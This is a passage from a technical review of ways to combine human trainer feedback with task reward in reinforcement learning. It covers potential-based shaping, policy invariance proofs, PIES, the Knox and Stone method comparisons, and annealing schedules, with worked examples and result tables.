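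Averaging also removes the way Advise lets the task reward override human feedback as the agent learns. If H is 0.1 and the adviser gives its favorite action a probability of 94%, the agent takes that action at least 85% of the time, even if it is certain from experience that the action is bad. Under multiplication, it would never take the action. In the formula used by Bhatta and colleagues, the weights depend only on the adviser's uncertainty, so a confident adviser continues to dominate the choice of action however much the agent learns.

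For some purposes this is an advantage. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses the average to steer agents already trained to maximize reward in text-based games, with classifiers that judge how ethical each action is. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) applies the method to agents that defend computer networks. A weight α sets the balance, from 0 for only the original agent's policy to 1 for only the second policy. The designers of the defense agents expect their operational objectives to conflict with the task reward, so they do not want the reward's influence to grow back as the agent becomes more certain.

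## The view that human feedback must be converted so that it cannot change the best policy

Some ways of adding a signal to the task reward provably leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the signal contains. If human feedback could be converted to such a form, a careless or overgenerous trainer might slow the agent's learning but could not change which policy is best. A designer who wants the agent's experience to eventually outweigh the trainer's feedback would not have to guess how small β must be or when to remove the trainer's influence.

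The mathematics behind this view comes from research on reward shaping, which adds an extra signal to the task reward to speed up learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and gave it extra reward for making progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly. A proof published a year later showed that one kind of extra reward never causes this problem.

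### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives extra reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves to a state with a lower one. The theorem is that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it.

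To prove it, add up the discounted extra reward along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on anything it did afterwards. Therefore

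Q\*_shaped(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions and rewards, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

In tasks that end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes, so shaping can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent starts next to two exits, in a state with a potential of zero. One exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent learns to take the exit with no reward. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

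Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this problem. The rule also applies when a time limit stops the episode in an ordinary state, though that state can keep its usual potential in other episodes. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero would not work, because the same imbalance could arise among the states just before the exits.

### Breaking the loop between A and B

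In the earlier example, a trainer approved of moving from A to B, and the agent circled between the two states instead of moving from B to a goal worth 10. Let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0, with γ = 0.99. Moving from A to B now earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Moving back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. A full cycle therefore adds 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.

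| Choice at B | Task reward alone | Feedback added with β = 1 | Feedback as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 49.7 | −1 |

The potential lowers both values by 1, so the gap between them remains 10. If Φ(B) were 50, both values would fall by 50 and the agent would still go to the goal.

The agent still earns a positive reward every time it moves from A to B, so the trainer's approval can guide it. But that reward is subtracted again when the agent leaves B, even if it leaves for the goal. The subtraction is needed there, although the trainer approves of that step too, because otherwise the agent would keep a bonus for ending the episode, as it did in Grześ's example.

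### Why a state potential suits feedback badly

The loop was easy to convert because approval for moving from A to B can be read as a judgement that B is a better state than A. But most feedback is about actions. TAMER's model Ĥ(s,a) ranks the actions within a state, while a state potential Φ(s) has only one value per state. The term −Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the potential can favor one action over another only if they lead to different states.

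A designer could reduce Ĥ to one potential per state, such as the highest predicted feedback for any action there, but this can send the agent in the wrong direction. Suppose a trainer gives +2 when a robot at the edge of a staircase turns away, and only +0.5 for ordinary driving in the middle of the room. The edge then has the higher potential, so the robot earns extra reward for approaching it. The theorem still guarantees that the best policy is unchanged, but the guidance is worse than none. In 2010, Knox and Stone tried a state potential built from Ĥ and got weak results.

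### Look-ahead advice

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan removed this restriction in 2003 by giving every pair of state and action its own potential. In their look-ahead advice, the extra reward is

F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum cancels as before, but what remains is −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain, the agent must therefore add the potential back when it chooses:

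a = argmaxₐ [Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a)].

Without this correction, an agent can do the opposite of what good advice recommends. Suppose it must choose between a ten-step route on the left, worth −10, and a six-step route on the right, worth −6. The trainer correctly prefers the right, and the designer gives the right a potential of 10 and the left a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are then −16 for right and −10 for left, so an agent that compares only these values goes left. Adding the potentials back recovers the original values of −6 for right and −10 for left, and the agent goes right.

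Look-ahead advice chooses actions with a formula that looks like action biasing with a constant bias. However, its learned Q-values gradually come to include the negative of the potential, which cancels the bias without a schedule. In action biasing, the Q-values do not account for the bias, so the designer has to reduce it.

### A fixed potential is a set of starting values

How the cancellation works is clearer from a second result of the same year. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards from a fixed state potential. The other receives only the task reward, but Φ(s) is added to all its initial Q-values. Write W(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) for the first agent. The error that drives its update is

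r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) = r + γ maxₐ′ W(s′,a′) − W(s,a).

The right-hand side is the ordinary Q-learning error for W. If both agents have the same experiences, their values therefore change by the same amount at every step. The agents also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax selection. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of values could initialize it to the potential and skip the shaping rewards.

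The same substitution works for look-ahead advice with SARSA, using W(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a). The corrected agent is then an ordinary SARSA agent whose table starts at Φ(s,a), so the trainer supplies a first guess at the Q-values and experience overwrites it. With a step size of 0.1, less than 10% of the guess is left after 22 updates. Advice lasts longer in rarely visited states, where the agent has little other information.

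Initializing the Q-table with predicted human feedback is attractive if feedback resembles a Q-value, as Knox and colleagues conjectured. But the predictions must also be similar in size to Q-values. In Mountain Car, unchanged predictions would leave the whole table near zero, which was a poor start for most of Knox and Stone's combined methods, so the designer still has to choose a scale and a starting level.

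### Turning any reward into a potential

Potentials are hard to choose by hand because one meant to encourage an action can produce a penalty or no shaping reward at all. In *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, Brys and Taylor consider a designer who encourages one action by giving it a potential of 1, with zero everywhere else. The shaping reward for taking that action is then 0 − 1 = −1. If the designer encourages an action in two successive states, the potentials cancel and, without discounting, the shaping reward is zero.

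In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, worked backwards from the reward the adviser wants to give, which they write R†. They looked for a potential that satisfies γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a). Rearranged, this is

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′).

This is the equation that Q-values satisfy when the reward is −R†, so the agent can learn Φ as a second value function, with the same kind of update it uses for Q. If an adviser gives +1 at every step forever and γ = 0.99, Φ settles at −100. The shaping reward is then 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, which matches the adviser's +1.

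Because Φ changes during learning, the method uses the latest value for the next action and the previous one for the current action:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′,a′) − Φₜ(s,a).

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that these rewards add up to −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, the agent would need no correction when it chooses an action.

The first test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The only task reward came at the goal, and the advice was +1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as ordinary extra reward got worse over time because it found a loop that gave more reward than reaching the goal. An agent that received the same advice through the potential function Φ learned much faster than one without advice.

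In the second task, cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was +0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. The table gives the average number of steps over 50 runs of 100 episodes. The first two columns of results use the best discount factor for each method, and the last uses 0.8 for all methods.

| Method | Last 10 episodes | Whole run | Last 10 episodes, γ = 0.8 |
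|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Advice added to the reward | 9,511 | 6,821 | 6,357 |
| Advice used directly as an action potential | 8,618 | 3,963 | 80 |
| Hand-made state potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 8,292 | 3,745 |
| Advice converted through a second value function | 9,982 | 9,181 | 8,662 |

The converted advice did best in every column. Adding the advice to the reward also worked fairly well, because an endless loop counts as success in this task. The converted advice worked best with a discount factor of only 0.4, which reduces a penalty ten steps away to about 0.01% of its value. Since the task reward was only a penalty for dropping the pole, the agent must have learned mostly from the advice.

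In both tasks, the advice came from a consistent rule. Harutyunyan and colleagues left human trainers for future work because a value function is harder to learn from inconsistent rewards.

### The flaw in the guarantee

Two parts of this argument conflict. Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals R† on average. An agent that receives this shaping reward without correction should learn the best policy for the task reward plus R†, and in the grid that policy goes in circles. The agent therefore cannot also be guaranteed to learn the best policy for the task reward alone.

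Behboudian and colleagues found the error in 2020. The agent keeps updating its Q-values after Φ has changed, so at time t the amount missing from Q(s,a) is the current potential, Φₜ(s,a). The original derivation used the initial potential Φ₀, which is right only for the first state and action the agent visits, so starting Φ at zero guarantees nothing about later choices.

They confirmed this on a 2-by-2 grid with an adviser that rewarded every move away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best policy, even when they increased the agent's early exploration. The agent found the best policy when it added Φₜ back each time it chose an action.

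But the corrected method failed when the advice was good. An agent whose adviser rewarded moves toward the goal learned more slowly than a SARSA agent with no adviser, because praise makes Φ more negative over time. Suppose praise has raised an action's Q-value by 0.2, and Φ for that action has since fallen to −0.5. The correction subtracts 0.5, so the action's value ends up 0.3 lower than it would have been without the praise.

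### Policy invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues then gave up on changing the reward. In their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward alone and Φ from the negated advice, and combines the two only when it chooses an action:

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)].

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 50, the advice has no influence after 50 episodes. The guarantee is the same as for action biasing with a fading weight, and it also depends on continued exploration.

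On the 2-by-2 grid, PIES found the best policy despite the bad adviser and learned slightly faster with the good one. On the 20-by-20 grid and a 200-step version of cart-pole, it learned faster with good advice than both plain SARSA and the corrected 2015 method.

These results depend on schedules that suited the advice. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues set C to 50 for the good adviser and 5 for the bad one because those values gave the best learning curves. A designer who knew in advance which advice was good would have little need for protection against bad advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the related criticism that a fixed schedule wastes experience on bad advice and can cut good advice short.

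In action biasing, Ĥ predicts the feedback for the next action only, whereas in PIES, −Φ adds up all the advice the agent can expect to collect. Behboudian and colleagues consider PIES more general because the agent takes the long-term consequences of following advice into account. But adding up future advice also brings back the loops that action biasing avoids. If both value functions describe the same policy, Q − ξΦ is exactly what a SARSA agent would learn with ξ times the advice added to its reward. The agent therefore circles between states A and B when ξ exceeds about 0.205, the same threshold as with added feedback.

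With PIES, the agent keeps the praise in a separate table, so unlike with added feedback, it has nothing to unlearn once ξ drops below the limit. It can then head for the goal immediately if it has already learned the value of that step. But ξ falls only at the end of an episode, so the agent can still get stuck in the loop, as it can with added feedback.

### What invariance is worth

Preserving the best policy does not guarantee faster learning. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the ideal state potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent then has almost nothing left to learn. In a corridor with a reward only at the far end, this potential would immediately penalize every step backwards, so the agent could learn the way before ever reaching the goal. But a designer would need to have solved the task already to know these values.

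A mistaken potential doesn't change the best policy, but it can delay or prevent the agent from learning it, just as bad starting values can, because the two are equivalent. In the example with two routes, a potential that lowered the SARSA agent's first estimate for the better route from −20 to −100 would raise the number of visits it needs to discover its mistake from about 240 to about 600. Wiewiora warns that when Q-values start below their true values, the time an agent needs even to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

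*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) separates the question of when shaping leaves the solution unchanged from the question of when it makes a task easier. Researchers have settled the first, at least for several well-defined forms of shaping, but know much less about the second. The second can be partly answered using the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping keeps this horizon short, learning time can depend on the size of a critical part of the task instead of the whole task.

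The framework also covers potentials that change during training, as they must if a trainer is still giving feedback. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a state potential can change at every step without altering the best policy, provided the agent uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters. An annealed potential must follow the same rule. Suppose Φ is 0 at A and 1 at B, the discount factor is 0.99, and the weight on Φ drops from 1 to 0.9 while the agent is moving from A to B. If the weight multiplies the shaping reward, the agent receives 0.99 for the move to B and loses only 0.9 for the move back, so the cycle yields a discounted gain of 0.099. If the weight is part of the potential, the agent receives 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 for the move to B and loses the same amount, after discounting, for the move back.

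Even then, the guarantee may apply to a different problem from the one the designer had in mind. If a trainer grades the agent against its usual behavior, the feedback depends on the agent's current policy, and so does a potential learned from that feedback. According to the framework, the proof then covers only an enlarged problem whose states include everything the potential depends on, so it does not guarantee that the best policy for the original task stays the same. The designer can avoid this by freezing the feedback model before the agent starts learning from task reward.

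The theorem applies even less directly to agents that use neural networks. Many of these agents learn from stored experience, and if the potential has changed since an experience was stored, the designer has to decide which version to use. Recomputing only the potential of the state the agent entered breaks the cancellation. Recomputing the potentials of both the state it left and the state it entered restores the cancellation for that moment, but each change to the potential still gives the agent a slightly different learning problem.

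Deep agents can also respond to changes that should not matter. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential changes nothing in a continuing task, but it measurably improved learning in a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko, cited in the framework. This is likely because adding a constant c changes the reward at every step by −(1−γ)c, which moves the values the network must learn closer to or further from its initial outputs.

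So far, the theory offers few results about human feedback. The framework classifies the 2015 conversion method as no longer having a formal guarantee, and PIES as action guidance rather than reward shaping proper. None of the 21 entries in its list of shaping methods that change during training uses live feedback from a trainer. This gap is partly due to how the entries were selected, since GUIDE adds live feedback to the task reward and would belong on the list. However, GUIDE also has no proof that it preserves the best policy.

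According to the framework, learning the potential instead of the reward is the most promising way to combine a rich source of advice with a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It cites a preprint in which a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, compares pairs of trajectories, and the agent learns a potential from the model's preferences. The framework lists the preprint's claimed guarantee as unverified, partly because the method recomputes stored rewards whenever the potential changes.

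## Which way of combining the signals performs best in direct comparisons

Proofs about the best policy don't show which method learns fastest. Finding out requires giving the same trainer's feedback to several methods and comparing the results. Knox and Stone did this with eight methods in 2010 and retested the best four on two tasks in 2012. Action biasing and control sharing performed best both times, but later experiments only partly support that ranking.

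### Eight ways to use one feedback model

All eight methods start from a finished feedback model, Ĥ, and use it to help a SARSA(λ) agent.

| Method | How the agent uses Ĥ | What reduces its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Added feedback | Adds weighted predictions to the task reward | The weight falls by 2% per episode |
| Extra feature | Treats Ĥ(s,a) as one more input to its Q-function | Learning, if the agent finds the input unhelpful |
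| Initial Q-values | Begins with Q-values that match a multiple of Ĥ | New experience |
| Q augmentation | Adds a constant multiple of Ĥ to Q, in choices and in updates | Learning, as Q comes to cancel the addition |
| Extra action | Gains an action that means "do what Ĥ ranks highest" | Learning, if other actions prove better |
| Action biasing | Adds weighted predictions to Q only when choosing | The weight falls by 2% per episode |
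| Control sharing | Lets Ĥ choose the action with some probability, at first 100% | The probability falls by 2% per episode |
| State potential | Earns extra reward for reaching states where the highest predicted feedback is greater | No schedule |

If the trainer's predicted feedback is added as an extra feature, the agent can in principle learn how much weight to give it. A SARSA(λ) agent estimates each Q-value as a weighted sum of features, and the designer sets only the starting weight of the new feature. But this weight affects estimates everywhere. If one bad update lowers it from 100 to 90, an action loses 8 points of value in every state where its predicted feedback is +0.8.

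The extra action has its own Q-values, which all start at a number the designer picks. A high number makes the agent copy the trainer at first. But the extra action always duplicates one of the ordinary actions, and the agent doesn't use what it learns about one to update its Q-value for the other.

For initial Q-values, Knox and Stone trained the Q-function on 100,000 random pairs of states and actions before the first episode. Q augmentation leaves the Q-function alone and adds the predictions wherever the agent uses it:

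Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ(Q(s′,a′) + βĤ(s′,a′)) − (Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a))].

This is look-ahead advice with βĤ as the potential, so if the values were stored in a table, it would be nearly identical to setting the initial Q-values. The two methods still got different results in 2010. One possible reason is the starting level. Knox and Stone describe training the initial Q-values toward a multiple of Ĥ, which would put many of them near or above zero.

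### The 2010 results

Knox and Stone compared the methods on Mountain Car, using two feedback models from the 19 trainers of the earlier study, the best performer and one near the middle. They ran each method at least 30 times with each model, for 500 episodes per run. If a method had a weight or a starting value to set, they reported the setting with the highest cumulative performance.

They tuned SARSA(λ) without a trainer and kept those settings for every method. There were two sets, one for Q-values that start at zero and one for Q-values that start at about −120. SARSA(λ) alone did better with zero, so that version served as the baseline. Nearly all the combined methods did better with −120:

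| Method, starting at −120 | Cumulative performance compared with SARSA(λ) alone | Final performance compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Higher, and the best of all eight | Higher |
| Control sharing | Higher, and second best | Higher |
| Added feedback | Higher | Higher |
| Q augmentation | Higher | Higher |
| Initial Q-values | No consistent gain | Higher |
| State potential | Slightly higher with the best feedback model only | Higher, but only marginally with one model |
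| Extra action | Higher with the best model, much lower with the typical one | No gain |
| Extra feature | Lower | No gain |

With the typical feedback model, several methods also beat the TAMER agent on both measures. The TAMER agent that used the best model was harder to beat because it drove well from the first episode and lost no reward to exploration. Only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward than that agent over the whole run.

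Action biasing had significantly better cumulative performance than control sharing, although their final performance was about the same. Knox and Stone attribute the difference to action biasing's gentler influence, since under control sharing the trainer's signal either decides an action completely or has no effect on it. But they had tried several weights for action biasing and only one starting probability for control sharing. When they later tried a range of settings for both, neither method was clearly better.

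The state potential had the least effect of the eight methods, which Knox and Stone took as a sign that feedback carries little information about states. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use such information. Their formula leaves out the discount factor, so it is a potential-based reward only when γ = 1.

Three of the four weakest methods (the extra feature, the extra action and the initial Q-values) change the Q-function before learning starts. That may have hurt them simply because the tuned settings no longer suited the changed function, in which case separate tuning could have improved their ranking. The methods with a fading weight all did well, but the effect of fading is hard to separate from that of the method itself, since each method either always faded or never did. In the cleanest comparison, action biasing did better than added feedback when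 both used the same predictions and the same schedule and differed only in where the predictions entered the algorithm.

### Whether the trainer raised the final level

The combined agents that performed better after 500 episodes might only have learned faster, so Knox and Stone ran SARSA(λ) alone ten more times, for 1,000 episodes each. Over the last hundred episodes, its average reward per episode was −102.8 with Q-values initialized to zero and −98.8 with Q-values initialized to −120. Nearly all the combined methods that had beaten SARSA(λ) at 500 episodes also beat these averages. They concluded that combining the signals achieved a level of performance that SARSA(λ) alone could not reach in twice the time and might never reach.

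By the end of the run, the agents were choosing actions almost entirely from their own Q-values, so the trainer was not directly responsible for that level. At a reduction of 2% per episode, even a weight of 100 falls to about 0.03 after 400 episodes, and control sharing follows Ĥ in only about one choice in 3,000. Any lasting benefit must have come from the experience the agents gathered earlier, under guidance.

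It is unclear whether SARSA(λ) could eventually have caught up. Knox and Stone tuned its step size and rate of random moves to maximize reward over 500 episodes, which favors fast learning. With settings chosen for a long run, it might have ended with higher reward without any trainer.

### Why high initial values work against a trainer

High initial Q-values draw an agent toward the actions that its trainer avoids. Suppose the recommended action in some state leads to the goal in 100 steps, so it is worth −100 without discounting. If all Q-values start at zero, the estimate for this action falls toward −100 as the agent follows the advice, while the estimates for the other actions stay at zero. A bias of 50 toward the recommended action is then too small to offset the gap, and the agent stops following good advice. If all Q-values start at −120, the estimate rises toward −100 instead. The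 recommended action ends up 20 points ahead of the others, so the agent still prefers it when the trainer's weight has dropped to zero.

Starting at −120 does not protect poor advice in the same way because, as Knox and Stone point out, −120 is low only compared with what a good policy earns. If the car needs 300 steps when it follows the trainer, the estimate falls from −120 toward −300 and the agent tries the alternatives. Starting slightly below what a good policy earns therefore favors good advice over bad, but the designer has to know roughly what a good policy earns.

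This also matters for neural networks, whose initial outputs are usually near zero. Zero is a high starting value in a task that penalizes every step, and a low one in a task where the only reward is positive and comes at the end. This difference alone could make the same steering method look weak in the first task and strong in the second.

### The 2012 experiments on two tasks

*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) reported a follow-up with a new implementation, and the full version appeared in 2012. The follow-up covered the four methods that had beaten SARSA(λ) on both measures, all with low initial values. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone rebuilt the two feedback models from the original training records and ran each method at least 40 times.

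The new task was cart pole, with a reward of +1 for every step the pole stayed up and 150 episodes per run. It had only one feedback model, which one of the researchers had trained. Full success again meant beating the task-reward learner and the TAMER agent on both measures.

| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
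| Q augmentation | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but the TAMER agents only on final performance | Full success, but significantly behind the two methods above |
| Added feedback | Same as Q augmentation | No significant difference from SARSA(λ) alone |

These results use the best weight for each method, which a designer with a new task would not know. Knox and Stone therefore also examined how performance changed with the weight β. They compared how much harm the worst value did, how wide the range of helpful values was, and whether any value helped in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then added feedback. The helpful range for action biasing ended near 100 in Mountain Car and near 200 in cart pole, and the range for control sharing ended near 2 and near 1, respectively. A weight that worked in one task was thus a reasonable first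 guess for the other.

Knox and Stone concluded that a method performs better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update to Q. Q augmentation affects both, and its performance fell in between. They recommend leaving the update "unmolested".

The most surprising result is that adding feedback to the reward fails in cart pole, because an endless loop counts as success there. The fading weight on the feedback, β, may partly explain this. If the predicted feedback is +1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the trainer contributes 100β to each Q-value, and all of these values become slightly out of date whenever β drops. With action biasing, the learned values do not depend directly on β.

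However, added signals can help in cart pole. Harutyunyan and colleagues got a large improvement in their version of the task by adding a simple piece of advice to the reward. Their advice came from a consistent rule, so the difference in results could be due to a person's uneven feedback, the fading weight or the settings.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

The two studies contain many runs, but the feedback came from only three people, one of them an author. Two of the three supplied the Mountain Car models in both studies. The error bars come from repeating runs 30 or 40 times, so they measure how much the results vary by chance in the agent's learning, not how the methods would rank with other people's feedback.

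Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ) with a linear Q-function throughout. They saw no reason to expect different results from other algorithms that learn values, but they had not tested any. Both of their tasks have a handful of state variables and two or three actions. According to Knox and Stone, Sridharan used action biasing to speed up learning in a third task, a simulated soccer exercise where three players keep the ball from two opponents. He set β according to how often the trainer's model and the agent's Q-values agreed on an action. His result adds to the evidence for action biasing, but not to the comparison between methods.

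The tests of Advise by Griffith and colleagues also directly conflict with the general rule about action choice, because control sharing scored below added feedback even when every label was correct. Action biasing did beat added feedback in those tests, so its advantage is better supported than the general rule. Najar and Chetouani's survey concludes that methods acting on the policy perform better overall, but it relies partly on these same experiments.

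### A repeat with other learners and more people

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) made the most similar later comparison in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They tested the same four methods with Q-learning, on the small Pac-Man grid that Griffith and colleagues had used and on a version of cart pole with episodes of up to 200 steps. The feedback came from programs and from ten volunteers who each completed five runs.

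| Task and trainer | Result |
|---|---|
| Pac-Man, program that responds at every step and is right 55% of the time | Action biasing and control sharing ahead; the other two about level with plain Q-learning |
| Cart pole, program that responds at 1% of steps and is right 80% of the time | All four about equal, and faster than Q-learning |
| Cart pole, program that responds at every step and is right 50% of the time | All four far worse than Q-learning; control sharing never settled |
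| Cart pole, same program but right 51% of the time | Added feedback slightly better than Q-learning |
| Pac-Man, volunteers | Action biasing and control sharing ahead |
| Cart pole, volunteers | All four slightly better than Q-learning |

The volunteers' results in Pac-Man support Knox and Stone's ranking, with more people and a different learner than in their study. The ranking did not hold in cart pole when the trainer made frequent errors, where the methods that act on the choice of action did far worse than those that act on rewards or values.

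This exception may depend on the lack of a feedback model in Yu and colleagues' agents. The action the trainer thought best counted as +10 and every other action as −10, so under action biasing or control sharing a wrong signal could immediately cause a wrong move. A feedback model averages over many signals, so random errors partly cancel before the agent acts. Added feedback gets some of the same averaging from the Q-values. If this is right, steering needs a feedback model more than added feedback does.

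The percentage in the first row of the table isn't comparable with the 55% label accuracy at which Griffith and colleagues' control-sharing agent did very badly in the same game, so the two results are less inconsistent than they look. Griffith and colleagues' trainer called one action right or wrong, so 55% is barely better than guessing. Yu and colleagues' trainer pointed out the best of four actions, where guessing would succeed only 25% of the time.

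Yu and colleagues gave all four methods the same starting weight, which fell steadily to zero by the end of training. They therefore avoided picking each method's best result afterwards, but one weight can suit some methods better than others. When they counted the trainer's signals as 100 instead of 10 in cart pole, added feedback and Q augmentation did much worse, even with few errors.

They also proposed an agent that picks one of the four methods for each episode. It is more likely to pick methods that have earned more task reward, and it also updates its ratings of the unused methods according to how likely they were to have made the same moves. With the volunteers in Pac-Man, this agent learned better than any single method. It mostly used action biasing early on and all four methods about equally by the end.

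### Comparisons in deep reinforcement learning

Deep-learning studies have made some of these comparisons. In grid-world experiments by Arakawa and colleagues, action biasing did better than added feedback after the simulated trainer stopped, though perhaps only because the trainer's influence lasted longer. A year later, Zhang and colleagues wrote in a survey of human guidance for deep reinforcement learning that effective ways to combine the two sources of reward were "yet to be explored".

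Other studies vary the type or source of guidance rather than the way it is combined with task reward. Kircher's (2019) master's thesis, *Learning from Human Feedback*, built a framework for linear and deep agents that learn from task reward, feedback and suggested actions. It combines them only through action biasing and control sharing, so it takes Knox and Stone's ranking as a starting point. In most of its experiments with real people, suggesting actions worked better than giving feedback on them. *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2025) compares feedback from people, people with a bias and language models, but uses all of it for reward shaping.

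Some deep methods do what the 2012 study advised against. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), feedback changes the Q-network directly, without a separate Ĥ. The network incurs a penalty when its top choice is an action the trainer marked bad, or when an action marked good is not its top choice. *FRESH* (2020) shapes the reward in tasks with high-dimensional states and lets the trainer judge states as well as actions, which could supply the information that seemed missing from the 2010 state potential.

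GUIDE is the best-known success for plain addition among the methods described so far, but it contradicts the earlier ranking less than it seems to. Its agents beat ones that learned from task reward alone, as agents with added feedback also did in Mountain Car. The dispute is about whether steering would have done better still, which GUIDE did not test because its experiments had no steering agent. Its 20-minute runs were also too short to show any loss in final performance.

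Addition may have an advantage in GUIDE's tasks that it lacked in Mountain Car, partly because the actions are different. Action biasing scores every available action and takes the highest, which is easy with Mountain Car's three actions but impossible with GUIDE's continuous range of directions and distances. GUIDE's agent has an actor network that outputs an action directly and learns from the critic's values. If the feedback isn't used to train the critic, the designer needs another way to influence the actor, such as training it to maximize Q + βĤ.

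A larger difference may be that GUIDE's agents learned from images. They had to learn which parts of an image mattered, whereas Knox and Stone's agents received position and velocity through features that already suited the task. The trainer's value at every step gave GUIDE's critic a useful training signal before the agent had found any treasure. Action biasing would give this signal to the feedback model but not to the Q-network.

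### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would compare agents that add predicted human feedback to the reward, use it to guide the choice of action, do both, or do neither. All the agents would use the same deep learning algorithm and the same set of feedback models. The tasks would include a maze shown as an image and the same maze described by a few coordinates, each with a short list of moves so that all the methods apply. If adding feedback to the reward performed best only with images, its advantage would lie in helping the network learn which visual features matter. If guiding the choice of action performed best in both versions, Knox and Stone's rule would hold well beyond the tasks they tested.

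The feedback should come from at least 20 people who are not researchers. At ten minutes each, this would take less than four hours in total, because every method can reuse the finished models. The experimenters would choose each method's weight using feedback from half of the people and report results only for the other half. They would try high and low initial values for every method and continue all runs, including the one without a trainer, until performance stopped rising.

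Tests with finished models cannot show how a trainer reacts to an agent that is also learning from task reward. The two leading methods would therefore need a second round of tests with live trainers. It makes sense to hold that round last because each run requires a new session.

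## When and how the trainer's influence should end

When all the feedback comes before the agent starts learning from task reward, a designer can fade out the trainer's influence on a schedule. A live trainer may still give useful feedback after hundreds of episodes, so it is harder to decide when to end the influence. If it ends too early, the agent ignores feedback that could still help. If it lasts too long, the agent keeps repeating the trainer's mistakes, and its performance levels off below what it could have reached with task reward.

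### The trouble with a fixed schedule

Knox and Stone's annealing schedule multiplies the weight on human feedback by 0.98 after every episode. The choice of this constant matters a great deal for the agent that circles between two states to collect praise. With a starting weight of 1, circling stops paying once the weight falls below about 0.205:

| Constant | Episodes until circling stops paying | Weight after 50 episodes |
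|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 79 | 0.36 |
| 0.998 | 792 | 0.90 |

A constant of 0.9 stops the circling soonest. But if the agent first reaches a difficult part of the task in episode 50, the trainer's advice about that part has almost no effect. A constant of 0.998 preserves the advice, but it also keeps circling worthwhile for the agent for almost 800 episodes.

No constant solves both problems, because the schedule depends on the number of episodes and not on what the agent has learned. Griffith and colleagues had this problem in their larger version of Frogger, where settings chosen for the small game ended the trainer's influence too soon. DQN-TAMER reduces the weight after every step, which helps if an episode never ends, but the reduction still doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

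A single weight is also the same in every state. An agent may have mastered the first half of a maze, where it no longer needs a trainer, but have learned nothing about the second half.

### A trainer who can step in at any time

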